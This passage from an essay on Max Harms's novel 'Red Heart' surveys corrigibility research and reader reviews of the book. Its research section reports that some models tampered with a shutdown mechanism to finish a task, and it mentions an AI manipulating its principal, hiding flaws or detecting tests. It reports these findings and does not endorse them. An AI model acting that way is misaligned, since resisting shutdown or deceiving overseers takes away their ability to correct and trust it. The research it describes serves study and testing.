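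Harms had also helped plan a training experiment. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (2025), which he wrote with Ram Potham, proposes collecting examples of corrigible conversations, written by both people and models, and training a model to imitate them. It also compares ways for the model to keep track of who its principal is and what that person wants. The model could rely on a long-running conversation, read a written description, store the knowledge in its parameters, or use a set of numbers that changes as the principal gives new guidance.

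*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) comes closest to testing corrigibility in a working system, though it takes a different approach. It describes a way to turn almost any goal into a version that accepts correction. The AI judges each action by the reward it would expect if it could block changes to its goal without losing any reward, and it considers only the immediate step. Since the calculation already assumes this protection, the AI gains nothing by resisting changes. Hudson proved that such an AI would have a reason to let people override it partway through an action. The method produced corrigible behaviour in gridworlds (simple simulated worlds made of squares) and in language models given the goal in their instructions.

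This challenges Harms's view that any second goal gives an AI a reason to resist. But Hudson's AI only has to accept changes that arrive through the proper channels, whereas Yunna is supposed to look for her own flaws and report them. Telling a language model to follow a goal is also much easier than training it to have one.

Work in 2026 has mostly concerned shutdown and the drives that lead an AI to resist it. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) measures how readily AI agents pursue instrumental behaviours. *ShutdownMod* (October 2026) turns recordings of agents at work into tests of how an agent responds when asked to shut down partway through a task. It uses tasks from benchmarks, such as SWE-bench for programming, and developers' real sessions. These tests are useful because other experiments that year had found that some models tampered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Realistic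 recordings may also address one of Gillen's worries, that a model could detect when it was being tested.

An AI could pass every shutdown test and still not be corrigible in Harms's sense, for example if it manipulated its principal or kept quiet about a flaw. *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, a survey from September 2026, distinguishes corrigible agents, which defer to legitimate principals, from submissive ones, which follow any instruction, even a malicious one. It lists as an unsolved problem how to build an agent that accepts legitimate correction and also refuses misuse.

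Harms now has some money to spend on better tests. McCluskey, who had defended the plan against Lunt, helped start a fund for corrigibility research in 2026, and Harms manages it. Harms's announcement, *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund*, promised more than $100,000 in prizes and a similar amount in grants. He received over 100 applications in the first round, for about $2.5 million in total, and *Corrigibility Research Fund grantees round 1* reports eight grants totaling $132,000.

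In *How I'm evaluating corrigibility grant applications*, Harms described corrigibility research as still "very nascent" and wrote that, to a first approximation, "nobody understands corrigibility, including me." Many applicants wanted to show that current models are incorrigible, which he called easy and not very interesting. He was more interested in what an AI wants than in whether its makers can force it to obey. Almost nobody had proposed philosophical work on the concept, a new attempt at the mathematics, or a study of how corrigibility training affects the AIs themselves.

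## How readers judged the novel

*Red Heart* has had few readers, and most of them liked it. By 21 May 2026, the novel had 43 ratings and 15 written reviews on Goodreads. Its average rating was about 4.3 out of five, with 21 readers giving it five stars, 15 giving it four, six giving it three and one giving it two. The trade and science-fiction magazines Kirkus, Publishers Weekly, Foreword and Locus do not appear to have reviewed it, so almost everything written about it is on Goodreads, blogs and forums.

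Many of these readers know Harms or work in his field. Their praise may well be sincere, but it is a poor guide to what an ordinary thriller reader would think. One of the longest reviews is by a friend of his who works in AI safety. The hosts of The Bayesian Conspiracy know him from Denver, where he helped them start a LessWrong group about a decade ago. Shapira, who recommended the novel when he posted *AI Corrigibility Debate*, shares Harms's fear of superintelligent AI. Three of the five advance endorsements on NetGalley come from AI researchers, one of them at Google DeepMind.

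Lunt, who doesn't share Harms's expectations about AI, reviewed the novel when it had one review on Goodreads. *I Read Red Heart and I Heart It* calls the novel a hidden gem and cites the modest readership of *Crystal Society* as evidence that good books don't always find an audience.

### Yunna's realism and her missing growth

Forrest H Bennett III, an AI researcher who endorsed the book on NetGalley, called it the most technically accurate novel about AI. Harms's friend, a former software engineer, had no complaints about the realism of its science-fiction elements and could say the same of almost nothing else in the genre. Eddie, a reader on Goodreads, found its treatment of alignment somewhat shallow compared with the real research, but better than any other he had seen in fiction.

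Readers disagreed about whether outsiders could follow the novel. The novelist Daystar Eld thought the explanations were clear enough for people without a technical background. Celene, another Goodreads reviewer, is married to an alignment researcher and suspected that parts of the book would have made no sense to her otherwise. Her doubt matters because Harms wrote partly for people outside the field, but too few of them have reviewed the book to settle the question.

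The most common complaint about Yunna is that characters keep mentioning her rapid progress but readers rarely see it. This was Peter McCluskey's biggest criticism in his review on his blog, Bayesian Investor. Her trainers are almost never surprised that she can do something that had looked hard for her. He was also unsure how close the race between rival projects was supposed to be, because the story lasts longer than he would expect if the characters felt as much urgency as they express.

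Srdjan made the same complaint more strongly. He read that a godlike intelligence was getting better and better but saw almost no payoff. A third reader, who posted in January 2026, thought the novel lacked both Yunna's self-improvement and any sense of urgency outside Bai's thoughts.

McCluskey partly excused Harms because he thought realistic signs of rapid progress might be too subtle for most readers to recognise, and he didn't want Harms to invent blatant breakthroughs. That justifies only the lack of a dramatic leap. A scene in which Yunna fails at a task in spring and manages it in summer would have been both realistic and easy to follow.

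Lunt thought the least realistic thing about the novel was how soon a nearly superhuman AI existed. Harms asked in the comments what seemed too strong about Yunna for a model of her size. Lunt named only the early date and the assumption that corrigibility isn't very hard to achieve, and agreed that the alternate timeline helped with the date. Lunt doubted the date after using language models to write code and finding their high benchmark scores unimpressive. Harms replied that humans could plausibly lose control of AI in 2028, although he expected it in the early 2030s, and that anyone who thought 2028 impossible should explain why.

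Lunt's reason has become less convincing. By October 2026, the shutdown test ShutdownMod could use recordings of AI agents doing software developers' real work. Those agents don't match Yunna, but the limits a programmer noticed in 2025 are weak grounds for ruling out an AI like her.

### Easier to believe than its rivals

Lunt also thought *Red Heart* would do more than *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to make a layperson take AI risk seriously, because Harms avoids the things that put people off such scenarios, including bioweapons, boiling oceans and an AI clever enough to control minds.

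A commenter on Lunt's review asked why the novel was more realistic than *AI 2027*, since *AI 2027* has no mind control and bioweapons hardly affect its plot. Lunt answered that *AI 2027* relied more on hacking, and that Harms portrayed AI speeding up AI research more realistically. Yunna also seemed to Lunt like an opponent the hero might beat, while the AI in *AI 2027* seemed like a god.

The commenter expected a real superintelligence to be much more like the god, beatable only in the sense that an amateur could in theory beat Magnus Carlsen at chess. Lunt said, "I probably agree." So Lunt was at least partly praising the novel for being easier to believe, which is useful for persuading people but doesn't make it a better forecast.

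McCluskey liked *Red Heart* as a complement to what he called the "excessive gloom" of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, though Harms largely agrees with that book's thesis.

### Bai as a spy

Srdjan's Goodreads review is the most detailed criticism of the thriller. He could believe that Bai, a Chinese software engineer, might hate the Party enough to spy for the United States, but not that he would do it without any doubt. Srdjan argued that Bai would have grown up with news of American wars in the Middle East and lessons about Korea and Vietnam, and would know that whatever replaced the Party could be worse. He thought it extraordinarily self-centred of Bai to tip the balance between two great powers because corrupt officials had hurt a favourite teacher.

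Srdjan also found Bai too relaxed for a spy who risks torture and death, and whose family could suffer for what he has done. Srdjan thought Bai's private thoughts were more like those of a libertarian engineer hiding his politics at a progressive technology company. Harms's friend had a different impression of Bai, as someone who constantly watches what he says and whose head is "not the best place to spend a few hours". Both can be right, because Bai is certainly careful but didn't seem afraid enough to Srdjan.

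Srdjan's last objection was to the ending. After a fairly grounded story about office politics and stolen research, Bai suddenly fights like James Bond, and Srdjan stopped believing in him. McCluskey also compared Bai to Bond but minded less. He thought Bai became a mild version of Bond almost by accident, which felt strange but mostly worked. Both reviewers noticed that Bai hardly changes during the book. McCluskey was also puzzled that, when Bai expects to leave China, he worries about minor characters but feels nothing about leaving the most important project in history.

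Harms invited this kind of criticism. He told 80,000 Hours that, apart from the premise, he had mostly not traded realism for entertainment, then added that he had probably failed and that readers should yell at him about it. In a footnote to *Red Heart is Now Available*, he also described two things films get wrong about violence. He wrote that knocking someone out for any length of time can kill them, and that running from a gunman often works because a moving target is hard to hit. The second point makes Bai's escape a little less absurd, but it doesn't answer Srdjan's objection that a software engineer had turned into an action hero.

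Readers disagreed about the novel's pacing. Gleb Tsipursky, who studies the psychology of how people adopt AI, finished the book in a few sittings and thought the plot never slowed down. Eddie called it gripping but preferred *Crystal Society*. The Goodreads reader from January 2026 described it as a slice of life in which little happens until a rushed ending, and was disappointed in retrospect. Another reader wanted more jokes.

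Rob Wiblin told Harms on 80,000 Hours that the novel was "incredibly gripping" and so close to the real world that it made him anxious. He had read only the first 20 per cent, which comes well before the gunfight, so his praise doesn't conflict with Srdjan's complaint. Srdjan still found the book interesting and different, and didn't regret reading it.

### The portrait of China

Srdjan's favourite part was the setting. He compared its attention to everyday rituals and manners to Ursula Le Guin's anthropological fiction, and felt he was reading about a truly different culture. Lunt suspected that Harms had lived in China. But Srdjan said he didn't know how accurate the portrait was, and Lunt claimed no expertise. Harms's friend checked some details and found no mistakes, but had read only a little about Chinese history.

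The early Chinese readers are better judges. One of them accused Harms of having a secret Chinese co-author. A literary agent had earlier told him he would probably need one. The same reader's praise appears on NetGalley, credited to Zhang San, a senior AI executive. Zhang San is the Chinese equivalent of John Doe, so the name is probably a pseudonym.

Another early reader, the historical linguist and translator Alexis Wu, who grew up in China, praised Harms's familiarity with the country's habits and tastes and was glad that he didn't make them exotic. In the version that Harms quoted under Lunt's review, Wu was describing the "scene-setting portions" of the chapters set in China. The NetGalley blurb replaces those words with the novel's title, which makes the compliment apply to the whole book.

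The sharpest criticism of the novel concerns how people behave in it. One commenter under Lunt's review called it "very much not an accurate depiction of China". Harms asked for details. He said his early Chinese readers had found the book broadly authentic, but that he had surely got some things wrong.

The commenter's example was Bai's sincere talk about moral philosophy with his Party boss. The commenter compared it to a story in which an American grabs a policeman's gun from behind and the two become fast friends, and said that heavy drinking after work would have made the talk a bit more plausible. Both this criticism and Wu's praise could be right, since a writer can get the food and furniture right and still misjudge what a man would dare to say to his superior. But a secret laboratory where young researchers argue about an AI's values isn't an ordinary Chinese office, and the commenter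 gave only one example.

Harms concedes more about his portrayal of the government than of the office. He told 80,000 Hours that the Party's zeal for AGI and AGI safety was his one major sacrifice of realism. Eddie thought the Chinese setting spared Harms the awkwardness of writing about real figures such as Elon Musk and Sam Altman.

### What a novel can do to its readers

Harms cares about accuracy in fiction because he thinks stories change what people do. His main example in *Red Heart is Now Available* is Ronald Reagan, who in 1983 watched *WarGames*, a film in which a teenage hacker nearly starts a world war. Reagan ordered a security review and learned that the real danger was worse than he had thought. His government then tightened its computer security. Harms also cites the physicist Leo Szilard, who had read H.G. Wells's novel about atomic bombs and remembered it in 1933, when Ernest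 Rutherford dismissed the idea of harvesting nuclear power. Szilard set out to prove Rutherford wrong.

Harms thinks part of the explanation is the conjunction fallacy, people's tendency to find a detailed story more likely than a vague one even though every added detail is another thing that could be false. Readers are also less defensive with a novel. Harms could give his Chinese communists a fair hearing without stopping to rebut them, because readers don't assume that an author agrees with his characters. And a novelist can decide a disputed question for the sake of the story, exploring what happens if an AI wants power without first proving that it would.

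These are plausible reasons, but the evidence is mostly anecdotes about people who remember being inspired. Harms admits that some of these people might have done the same things anyway.

He also thinks this power gives authors a duty to "debias our work", so that readers come away better at predicting the real world. The danger is greatest when a falsehood sits in the background of a story and concerns something readers haven't experienced. He advises authors to draw attention to an uncertain question and let readers think about it before the story answers it.

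The novel's secret Chinese project, which has overtaken every American laboratory, is this kind of background. Harms doesn't believe such a project exists, but few of his readers can judge. On 80,000 Hours, Wiblin asked him whether he worried about encouraging an arms race or a fear of China. Harms said he did, although he had written the book against arms races. He called it "incredibly stupid" to build AGI first because a bad person or the Chinese government might otherwise get it.

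Wiblin then asked whether fiction might be too persuasive, since a reader spends five or ten hours in a world that may be unrealistic. Harms said that any conversation carries the same risk and that he wants sceptical readers. He cares more that they think hard about arms races than that they agree with him, because someone who reaches the right conclusion for bad reasons may later start another OpenAI.

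None of the Goodreads reviewers called for America to race China to build AI. Daystar Eld hoped the novel would help people see that they are on the same side despite their ideologies. Lunt concluded that both countries' systems lead to bad outcomes when resources are scarce. This is mildly reassuring, but many of these readers were worried about AI before reading the book. Someone who already sees China as the enemy might react differently to a story in which China wins.

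Harms told Wiblin that he could explain why racing is foolish, but the conversation moved on. McCluskey made his own case a month after the novel came out, in *Beating China to ASI* (2025), a blog post about artificial superintelligence. He set aside the possibility that AI kills everyone and assumed that any superintelligence would be loyal to at least one person. He thought that if one person ended up ruling the world through it, that person's character would matter far more than their nationality, because leaders within each country differ more than the countries do. He clearly preferred an American victory mainly in a future where AI leaves governments much as they are, which he considered the least likely of the futures he described.

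The argument fits the plot of *Red Heart*, in which the project's director is secretly training the AI to serve him rather than the Party. But McCluskey had written much of the post before he read the novel, and said the novel had not influenced it.
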